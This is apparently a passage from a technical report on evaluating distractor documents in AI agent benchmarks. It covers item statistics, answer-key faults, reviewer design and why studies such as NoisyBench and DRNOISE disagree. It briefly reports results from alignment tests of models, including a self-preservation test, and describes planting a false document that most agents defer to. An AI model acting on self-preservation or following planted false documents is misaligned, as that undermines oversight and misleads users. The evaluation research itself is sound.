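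A distractor with positive discrimination is more worrying than an unpopular one. *A Practical Comparison of Selected Methods of Evaluating Multiple-Choice Options* (Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek, 2020) gives an example in which 80 percent of high scorers and 30 percent of low scorers chose a supposed distractor. Only 20 percent of high scorers chose the option marked as correct, compared with 70 percent of low scorers. The examiner may well have marked the wrong option as correct.

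Examiners also calculate the correlation between choosing a distractor and the total score. The ordinary version compares students who chose the distractor with everyone else, including those who chose a different wrong option. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek recommend a version by Attali and Fraenkel that compares them only with students who answered correctly:

PB<sub>DC</sub> = ((M<sub>D</sub> − M<sub>DC</sub>) / S<sub>DC</sub>) × √(P<sub>D</sub> / P<sub>C</sub>).

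M<sub>D</sub> is the mean score of students who chose the distractor. M<sub>DC</sub> and S<sub>DC</sub> are the mean and standard deviation for students who chose either the distractor or the correct answer, and P<sub>D</sub> and P<sub>C</sub> are the shares who chose each. Suppose 20 students choose the distractor and average 50 points, 60 answer correctly and average 70, and the standard deviation for these 80 students is 15. Their mean is 65, so the result is (−15/15) × √(20/60), or −0.58. A good distractor should produce a negative result like this. If another 40 students chose other wrong options and averaged 20 points, all the students who didn't choose the distractor would average exactly 50. The ordinary correlation, which compares them with those who did, would then be zero and make a good distractor look useless.

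### Applying the analysis to documents

An agent relying on a document is equivalent to a test-taker choosing an option in a multiple-choice question. The evaluator first ranks the agents by their scores on tasks other than the one under review, because a wrong answer key for that task would make agents that answered it correctly look weaker. The evaluator then calculates how often strong and weak agents rely on each distractor.

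The 5 percent threshold doesn't work for agents because a student picks one option, while an agent can rely on several files. An agent that relied on each of Marlow's 54 distractors in 2 percent of runs would rely on about one per run, yet every distractor would fall below the threshold. Agent runs also have no single correct option to compare with. The nearest equivalent to Attali and Fraenkel's method is to compare runs that relied on the distractor with runs that answered correctly and relied on no distractors.

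Students also see every option, while an agent sees only the files it finds. Suppose strong agents open a file in 90 percent of runs and rely on it in 45 percent, and weak agents open it in 20 percent and rely on it in 10 percent. Discrimination is +0.35 because the strong agents are better at finding the file. Both groups rely on it in half of the runs in which they open it.

The small number of models is a harder problem, because the top 27 percent of ten models is about three. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used similar statistics in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* to flag 50 suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84 percent of them. The method worked better with more models and more varied ones, and the researchers recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

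Repeated runs do not make up for having few models. If three strong models are run 20 times each and rely on the file in 45 percent of the runs, one model could have relied on it every time and the other two only three or four times each. The evaluator should therefore look at each model's rate separately and treat the statistic as a reason to read the file, not as proof of a fault.

### A distractor that strong agents prefer

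Suppose several strong models cite Marlow's contract with Tarn as support in 45 percent of their runs, while weak models cite it in 10 percent. The plan for the folder lists the contract as an ordinary business file, so even weak models should seldom rely on it. A reviewer might find any of the following.

| What the contract contains | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A note of September 20 that Tarn has returned the second payment for T-311 | Wrong key: Marlow paid no supplier twice | Correct the key, or remove the note and rerun the task |
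| A clause that lets Marlow pay each invoice in two equal instalments | Ambiguity: two instalments fit the question's definition of a double payment, though Marlow may not have overpaid | Define a double payment as paying more than the invoice total |
| A schedule that gives the total of T-311 as €4,180 | Unlabelled evidence: each payment covered the whole invoice | Relabel the contract as evidence |
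| Only general terms of business | Sound distractor: the strong agents misread it or cited it carelessly | Keep it |

The agents' answers help narrow this down. If agents still report T-311 in the runs where they cite the contract, unlabelled evidence is more likely. If they instead agree on a different answer for the same reason, the reviewer should suspect the answer key or the question.

The grader can also be at fault. Truong and colleagues found a question whose grading program accepted "$7" as the total price but rejected "$7.00". If Marlow's grader rejected "T311" because it lacked the hyphen, it would penalize an agent for its punctuation, and changing the documents wouldn't fix that.

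If the rates were reversed, at 10 percent for strong agents and 45 percent for weak ones, the distractor would be working as intended. A file that neither group cites adds length but tests little. That is acceptable for a canteen menu, which is included as bulk, but if no agent relied on the April bank letter, the evaluator might replace it with a closer match.

An item can be faulty even when its results look normal. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, studied a mathematics question whose answer key was wrong on the PSAT, a practice test for American college admissions. Even a detailed analysis of answers from almost 830,000 students would not have revealed the mistake.

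### The WORTH pilot

Discrimination helps little when strong and weak models make the same error. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, report such a case from a pilot with two purpose-written Chinese mystery stories. Models had to pick out the key clue sentences and name the people who took part in a killing. They received each story in one piece and had no tools, so the distractors were characters and sentences instead of files.

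The second story had nine candidates, three of them guilty. In 31 of 37 usable runs, the models named the same wrong trio of Father, Jia Changgeng and Director Huang. In 16 of those runs they named only these three, and in the other 15 they added more names. All eight models made this error.

Zou and Xu leave open whether the models accepted a plausible story without looking for evidence against it, the distractor design was "too effective", or both. They find signs of the first explanation. The models selected an incriminating sentence in 25 runs but never selected the sentence next to it, which gave a suspect an alibi. However, the alibi covered only "most of the time", so it was weak evidence of innocence.

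The question was also ambiguous, because the story describes three deaths, the answer key covers two of them, and the prompt did not say which ones counted. Father and Director Huang were correct answers in the first story, which apparently concerned the third death. A model that considered all three deaths therefore had some reason to name Father and Director Huang. This would not explain why it chose Jia Changgeng, who was not a correct answer in either story.

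Two other results from the pilot look more like faults in the test than model weaknesses. All 37 runs selected the same sentence, which was not on the authors' list of key clues. It describes how a victim died, with only the victim's footprints leading to the tree where the body hung. The prompt asked for sentences relevant to the method of killing, so in this report's terms the sentence is probably unlabelled evidence. In the first story, none of 30 runs named the narrator, who had unwittingly helped to cause a death, as a participant. One run called the narrator an "innocent tool being exploited". Whether such a person counts as a participant depends on how the term is defined, and the first story's prompt did not define it.

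Zou and Xu propose marking the key clues in the text to see whether the models change their answers. They add that testing the strength of the misdirection would need another version with the same facts but less emphasis on the suspicious behaviour.

### Expert review and human baselines

Expert reviewers should first answer the question without seeing the key, because a reviewer who starts with the key may read the files in whatever way makes it correct. For Marlow, two or three accountants would receive the question and the 60 files, but not the labels or the agents' answers. Each would write down an answer and the files that support it. The evaluator would then show them the agents' argument and ask whether a careful accountant could accept it. The evaluator should also include some tasks that raised no suspicion, so that a request for review does not itself suggest a fault.

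One reviewer is not enough to tell a hard distractor from a faulty one. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026), a study of image search, had three people judge captions retrieved by four models, without knowing which model had retrieved each one. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 to 0.68 for each pair of judges, which means that any two of them disagreed on roughly one caption in six.

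A language model can do a first pass. Truong and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to check questions from a mathematics benchmark, given their official answers and several models' responses, and 98 percent of the faults it reported were real. Most were grading errors, which a reviewer can find only by comparing responses with the key. When the model is checking for ambiguity or unlabelled evidence, it makes sense to withhold the key from it too.

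A human baseline measures how often qualified people make the same error under similar conditions. If most accountants also rely on the Tarn contract, the evaluator should suspect the item before blaming the agents. If hardly any do, the agents probably have a weakness. The accountants need the same files, search tool and instructions as the agents, and only their first attempts should count. Ten or so accountants will give only a rough estimate.

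Thousands of people have played the two WORTH stories as online games, and the records of their play could show whether human readers also suspect the trio. Zou and Xu have not finished cleaning these records and report no human scores. The comparison will be imprecise because players read the story in stages.

Agreement among people does not prove that a distractor is sound, because they can all miss the same ambiguity. In *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) examined a faulty question about a rolling circle from the SAT, the main American admissions test. The question had gone through a major testing organization's process, and more than 100,000 students had answered it. They concluded that it could still be considered ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference.

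### Rules for dropping items

Correcting faulty questions can change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K after faulty questions were revised. An evaluator who reviewed only the items a favoured model failed could therefore raise that model's rank without intending to.

The evaluator should write the rules before seeing any results. For Marlow, the rules might require a review of every distractor that strong agents rely on more often than weak ones, every distractor that more than half of the models rely on, and a random sample of the rest. The evaluator would change an item only if at least two of three reviewers found the same fault, would apply each correction to all agents, and would publish the scores from before and after.

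The rules should not let the evaluator drop an item just because strong agents fail it. The statistics rest on the assumption that a single ability explains most of the results, but an agent can be good at search but careless about dates. Deleting every such item would remove evidence of these weaknesses and make the existing ranking look more certain than it is.

### Distractors chosen because they fooled a model

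Evaluators sometimes make a test harder by trying many distractors on one agent and keeping those that fool it. This is unfair to that agent. Suppose agents A and B each rely on 40 of 200 candidate distractors, with 10 in common. If the evaluator keeps A's 40, A's distractor uptake on them is 100 percent and B's is 25 percent, although both had an uptake of 20 percent on the full set.

The method also raises the share of faulty distractors. If the 10 shared files are really unlabelled evidence, both agents were right to use them, and these faulty distractors go from 5 percent of the candidates to 25 percent of the final test.

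In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues used 18 models in turn to filter easy questions out of four datasets. Almost every model fell in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model. Stronger filters also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. On one dataset, most models scored 80 to 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after the strongest filter. With the scores so close together, small differences could reorder the models.

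Choosing distractors that rank high in one search tool causes a similar bias. Beňová and colleagues measured how often models scored a correct image or caption above a wrong one. On one benchmark, the correct item outscored 77 to 88 percent of the wrong items that only other models had retrieved, but only 19 to 46 percent of those that the model being tested had retrieved itself. They call the second comparison "circular by construction" because it consists of the model's own worst errors. The first comparison is slightly biased the other way because it omits those errors.

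Distractors are therefore better chosen with several different models and search tools, none of which will be tested. Phang and colleagues suggest combining varied models for this reason, but warn that it would not reduce the share of disputed items. People still have to check the selected files, but checking cannot correct for a narrow selection. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* used one search service and one model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to pick the 30 candidates to be checked for each query, so the hard negatives could still favour some systems over others.

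For a folder as small as Marlow's, the evaluator can avoid most of the problem by using the written specification to choose the 20 hard negatives and keeping them whether or not they fool anyone in a trial run. If the evaluator adds harder files after a trial, the report should give their uptake separately and base it on new runs, because some will have fooled the trial model only by chance.

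## How much distractors harm performance, and why studies disagree

Estimates of the harm from distractors range from about one percent of a model's score to nearly all of it. In *MUDDLE*, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost at most about 2 points when Luo and colleagues added up to four documents to the one that held the answer. In *DRNOISE*, it lost 70 points after the evaluators added a single document. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from what the documents contained, what the task required and how the researchers scored the answers.

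### The averages in NoisyBench

NoisyBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, reports some of the largest falls in performance from material meant to be irrelevant. It tests seven models on 11 datasets covering answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, tool use, and alignment (including bias and self-preservation). Each model's average score fell in all three noisy conditions, by 7.6 to 80.6 percent of its score without distractors.

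The 80.6 percent belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model tested with hard negatives, and it depends heavily on how Lee and colleagues averaged the datasets. They used the harmonic mean, which for *n* scores is

*n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ).

The harmonic mean penalizes uneven performance, because a low score adds a large term to the denominator. That can be sensible, but a score close to zero can outweigh all the others combined. With hard negatives, the small model scored 0.8 on a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, and between 8.1 and 61.0 on the other ten datasets. The 0.8 accounts for 72 percent of the denominator. If it had been 0.4, the harmonic mean would have dropped from 6.3 to 3.7, while the ordinary mean would have dropped by only 0.04 points.

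With ordinary means, the model's average falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45 percent. Leaving out the shop tasks but keeping the harmonic mean gives a similar fall of 51 percent. The same recalculation for all seven models reduces most of the falls:

| Model | Random documents, as published | Random documents, ordinary mean | Hard negatives, as published | Hard negatives, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
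| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 8% | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25% | 15% | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% | 13% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 22% | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15% | 14% | 41% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64% | 25% | 81% | 45% |

Hard negatives harm every model more than random documents do under either average, so that finding is sound. Some of the smaller comparisons are unreliable because they change with the choice of average. For the last model, random documents look far worse than random chat histories in the published falls (64 percent against 29 percent), but with ordinary means the falls are 25 and 23 percent.

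The harmonic mean also exaggerates the benefit of remedies. When Lee and colleagues trained the small model with an extra reward for picking out useful information in its reasoning, its harmonic mean with hard negatives rose by 306 percent. Its ordinary mean rose by 58 percent, which is still a large improvement.

The shop tasks also have a stricter scoring rule than most of the other datasets. A task counts only if the model succeeds on all of a set number of attempts, whereas outside the tool tests one success is enough. The same harm from distractors can therefore look severe on one dataset and be invisible on another. For example, if distractors lower a model's chance of success on each attempt from 80 to 70 percent, its chance of succeeding on all of four attempts falls from 41 to 24 percent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts stays above 99.9 percent.

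The paper says that "mere random distractors" are enough to make models misaligned, but the low scores it cites come from the hard-negative rows of its table. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the bias test fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. The hard negatives, as noted earlier, may also have changed some of the correct answers.

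Random text did affect scores on other alignment tests. An unrelated chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the self-preservation test from 84.4 to 53.7, while hard negatives lowered it only to 82.5. But most of the distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, so comparing these scores with the clean version doesn't separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length. In a separate experiment that kept the total length fixed, mixing the three kinds of distractor did more harm than any one kind, so length can't be the whole explanation.

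Lee and colleagues also gave the models an agent workflow, with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. With this workflow, the models scored higher than they did alone when there were no distractors, but lower in all three noisy conditions. The researchers suggest that agents rely on whatever a tool returns, carry errors from one step into the next, and retrieve more irrelevant text as a result. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not separate them, and it used only one software library. Still, the result means that evaluators can't infer an agent's robustness from the underlying model's score.

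### One false document in DRNOISE

In one of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE*, an agent has to identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024, and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. This requires matching supplier codes to names, checking when each certificate expires and comparing scheduled with actual deliveries. Two separate sets of records lead to Brindle Components, but no document names it as the answer. The noisy version adds a short review in a trade publication that names Orison Fabrication instead, contradicting the records.

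| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Fall in points | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

Conditional deference covers only the tasks an agent solved without the false document. It is the share of those tasks on which the agent gave the document's answer when the document was present. In one run, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the false documents and gave the false answer on 68 of them when the documents were present, so its conditional deference was 84 percent.

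Unlike the fall in accuracy, the measure separates agents that adopted the false answer from agents that failed in some other way, and it does not make a weak agent look robust. Qwen3-32B lost only 7.3 points because it had few correct answers to lose, but it switched to the false answer on 61.3 percent of the tasks it had solved. The measure is less informative for yes-or-no questions, where every wrong answer matches the false one. However, those make up only ten of the 100 tasks, and without them GPT-5.4's rate in that run would still be at least 87 percent.

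These results are weak evidence about how irrelevant documents affect performance. Even without the false document, each task's records were mixed in with plenty of irrelevant ones, the roughly 100,000 web pages of *BrowseComp-Plus*, and four of the five models still solved more than 80 percent of the tasks. The false document is relevant because, like the Marlow memo, it answers the question directly, and an agent can reject it only by comparing its claim with the records. Conditional deference therefore mainly measures whether an agent checks a false claim, rather than whether it can filter out irrelevant material.

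Further tests on GPT-5.4 support this reading. When given all the relevant records directly, the model answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it, so it could evidently resolve the conflict when it didn't have to search. The true answer was also harder to reach than the false one. With the false document present, replacing one set of records with a report that stated the true answer raised the score from 12 to 63.

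Instructions also helped: a general request to verify the answer raised the score from 12 to 28, and a specific warning about summaries that state an answer directly raised it to 67. Putting such a warning in the prompt would give away part of the test, but the size of the change means that the 66 to 88 points are not a fixed property of the models.

The source's apparent authority made less difference than one might expect. Conditional deference was 84.0 percent for the trade review, 82.7 percent when the same claim came from an official audit report, and 54.3 percent for a hedged post on an anonymous forum. The fall also occurred in a different research agent, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 went from 70 to 22 percent.

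The paper also gives a simple model of how a capable agent can fail this often. Imagine an agent that solves every task when there is no false document, and always answers correctly once it has seen enough to refute one. It needs *m* steps to reach the refutation, and after reading the false claim it has a probability *s* of stopping before each step. The probability that it gives the false answer is then

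1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

To refute the Marlow memo, an agent must open at least three files: the payment register and the two Tarn slips. If it opens one file per step and has a 20 percent chance of stopping before each, it will repeat the memo's claim in about 49 percent of runs. A larger step budget would not help, because the agent stops by choice. This estimate excludes runs where the agent finds the contradicting records and still gives the false answer, which also happened in *DRNOISE*.

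### A true statement about the wrong year

Comparing *MUDDLE* with *DRNOISE* suggests that false documents do far more harm than hard negatives, but the two studies differ in many other ways. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of document directly. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions comes with three short texts. For a question about the minimum wage in California on January 1, 2015, for example, one text gives the correct amount. Another, the hard negative, truthfully gives the amount for January 1, 2016. The third falsely gives the 2016 amount as the figure for 2015, so it points to the same wrong answer as the hard negative.

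The researchers tested six open-weight models, using only questions that each model answered correctly from memory.

| Texts the model received | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Hard negative alone | 29.3% |
| False text alone | 75.4% |
| Hard negative and evidence | 0.9% |
| False text and evidence | 21.0% |

The hard negative did almost no harm when the evidence was also present, which fits the small effects in *MUDDLE*, where the source document was always in the prompt. Without the evidence, the hard negative misled the models on more than a quarter of the questions they could otherwise answer. An agent that reads one file at a time lacks the evidence for part of every run. If Marlow's agent opens the April letter about Pell first, it has nothing yet to weigh against the letter.

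The order of the documents also mattered, mainly for the false text. Models chose the wrong answer 38.1 percent of the time when the false text came before the evidence and 3.9 percent when it came after. An evaluator who always placed the evidence first could conclude that false documents are nearly harmless.

Some of the errors came from models failing to notice that a hard negative was about something else. When asked directly, they recognized this for only 62.4 percent of the hard negatives, although each text stated its own year, place or subject. Even after judging a hard negative correctly, models chose the wrong answer on 20.3 percent of those questions when it was the only text they had.

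The six models were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and had to reply with a single letter. Larger models that can reason before answering may do better. But the gap between hard negatives and false documents is so wide that a study's mix of the two probably accounts for much of its result.

### Broken tools and surplus information

A distractor can also reach an agent through a tool's output. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered user messages or tool results in two sets of service tasks, and only tool results in a set of questions about Wikipedia. Scores fell by an average of 20.8 percent across 24 models.

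That average combines very different problems. Tool calls that failed outright did the most damage, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful problem on the user's side. Redundant information, the type closest to a distractor, did comparatively little damage. In one example, the agent asks how many bags a passenger may take, and the reply includes a system log number and the time of booking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79.5 percent of the shop tasks with normal tool results, 72.4 percent with redundant ones, 58.1 percent when the results contained misleading remarks, and 39.3 percent when the tools failed. Quoting the 20.8 percent as the effect of irrelevant information would therefore overstate that effect, at least for tasks like these.

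The detailed tables appear to contain copying errors, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. In one, the scores with redundant tool results are identical to the normal scores for all 16 models. In another, three different models have the same row of results.

For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the beginning or the end. The researchers suggest that agents are more cautious early on and have fewer choices left to get wrong late in a task. If so, tests that show an agent everything at the start may underestimate the harm.

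### Irrelevant text that helps

Studies disagreed about distractors before they were tested on agents. In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant material easily distracts language models. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that random documents can sometimes improve answers, depending on where they are placed. Luo and colleagues, who summarize both studies, note that this early work used short passages rather than whole documents.

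*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why distractors can either help or hurt. The study examined how five small next-word prediction models process such text. In its main example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is", and the researchers measure how its raw score for "Berlin" changes when another text comes first. A sentence giving the capital of France raised the score by 1.8, presumably because it shows the model what kind of answer to give. A sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, nearly as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich (2.6). The single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2.

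The sentence about France is closer to the question than the one about computers, yet it helped. This doesn't fit the idea that distractors do more harm the more they resemble the evidence, but it is only one example, and a change in score may not change the answer. With a larger model and a longer task, a closely related sentence could supply a wrong answer, as in *MisleadQA*.

The sentence about computers doesn't name another capital, so it cannot lower accuracy by making the model believe a false claim. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the effect to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. These heads shifted some of their attention to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the correct answer. When the researchers blocked about ten heads in each model, or 1 percent of the total, from attending to the added text, the models regained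 on average 57 percent of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks. The models could still use helpful text almost as well as before.

### Longer reasoning with distractors

In NoisyBench, longer reasoning went with worse answers when distractors were present. Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times, sorted the five answers by length and compared the accuracy of shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, the results varied by dataset, with longer answers worse on the bias test but better on the shop tasks. With hard negatives, longer answers were worse on every dataset they tried.

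Because the comparison is between answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the result, but confusion could. A model that pursues a wrong approach because of a distractor may both write more and answer wrongly, without the extra length causing the error. Consistent with this, models wrote more when the distractor resembled the question more closely, but not when the distractor was longer. To find out whether reasoning itself does harm, an evaluator would have to set the amount of reasoning in advance, for example by running the same tasks at a low and a high limit.

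*AgentNoiseBench* comes closer to this, because it tested several models with reasoning both on and off. The paper reports that reasoning models were less robust in most scenarios and tended to build elaborate explanations around the noise. The results in its main table are more mixed. On one set of service tasks with faulty tools, five of the seven models run in both modes lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22 percent with reasoning and 32 percent without. But on the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-Max lost 33 percent with reasoning and 23 percent without.

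In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 searched too little when the false document was present, and instructions to keep checking improved its answers. This is compatible with the finding that too much reasoning can hurt, because thinking longer about the same misleading text is different from looking for more evidence. Evaluators should therefore record reasoning length and the number of searches separately.

### What accounts for the spread

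The studies disagree partly because they use different units. *MUDDLE* and *DRNOISE* report drops in percentage points, while the other two benchmarks report them relative to the original score. The table below gives relative drops for all four, with ordinary means for NoisyBench.

| Study | What the researchers added | Where the evidence was | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUDDLE* | Four hard negatives | In one document in the prompt | 1 to 8% |
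| NoisyBench | Random documents | Varied by dataset | 8 to 25% |
| NoisyBench | Hard negatives | Varied by dataset | 21 to 45% |
| *AgentNoiseBench* | Faulty, misleading or redundant messages | In tool results and users' messages | 21% on average |
| *DRNOISE*, four strongest models | One false document | In several records that the agent had to find | 73 to 99% |

The kind of distractor explains more of the disagreement between studies than any other factor. In direct comparisons, false documents harmed performance more than hard negatives did, and the citations in *Dr-CiK* follow the same pattern. But hard negatives did much more harm in NoisyBench than in *MUDDLE*, so other factors also matter.

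Some of that remaining gap may come from where the documents came from. Luo and colleagues used real documents, while a model wrote many of the hard negatives in NoisyBench. The tasks also differ. Those in *MUDDLE* involve finding facts in a document, whereas several NoisyBench datasets require tool use or long chains of reasoning, where one early mistake can make the result wrong.

How much distractors harm a model can depend on the task. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on *MuSiQue*, whose questions draw on several paragraphs, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 80.0 to 67.2 on *MuSiQue* and from 76.0 to 41.4 on mathematics. An evaluator's ranking of the two models would therefore depend on which dataset they used. Larger Qwen3 models generally lost less than smaller ones, but the results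 for 14 and 32 billion parameters were almost the same.

Training can greatly reduce the harm from distractors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a test in which irrelevant documents lowered factual accuracy by 30 to 40 percent compared with no documents. After the developers trained the model on questions with irrelevant documents attached, the drop was 10 percent. The test itself may have encouraged the model to rely on the irrelevant documents, because each prompt began with four worked examples whose documents did contain the answer.

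Most of these figures come from models that newer ones have surpassed, and the performance drops may differ in size for newer models. *MisleadQA* used two models from late 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only to help write or check the questions. The earlier results for Codex, running on GPT-5.5, and for Claude Opus 5.5 show that newer systems still have trouble with false or missing evidence. They don't show how much performance would drop if an evaluator added only irrelevant files and left the evidence in place.
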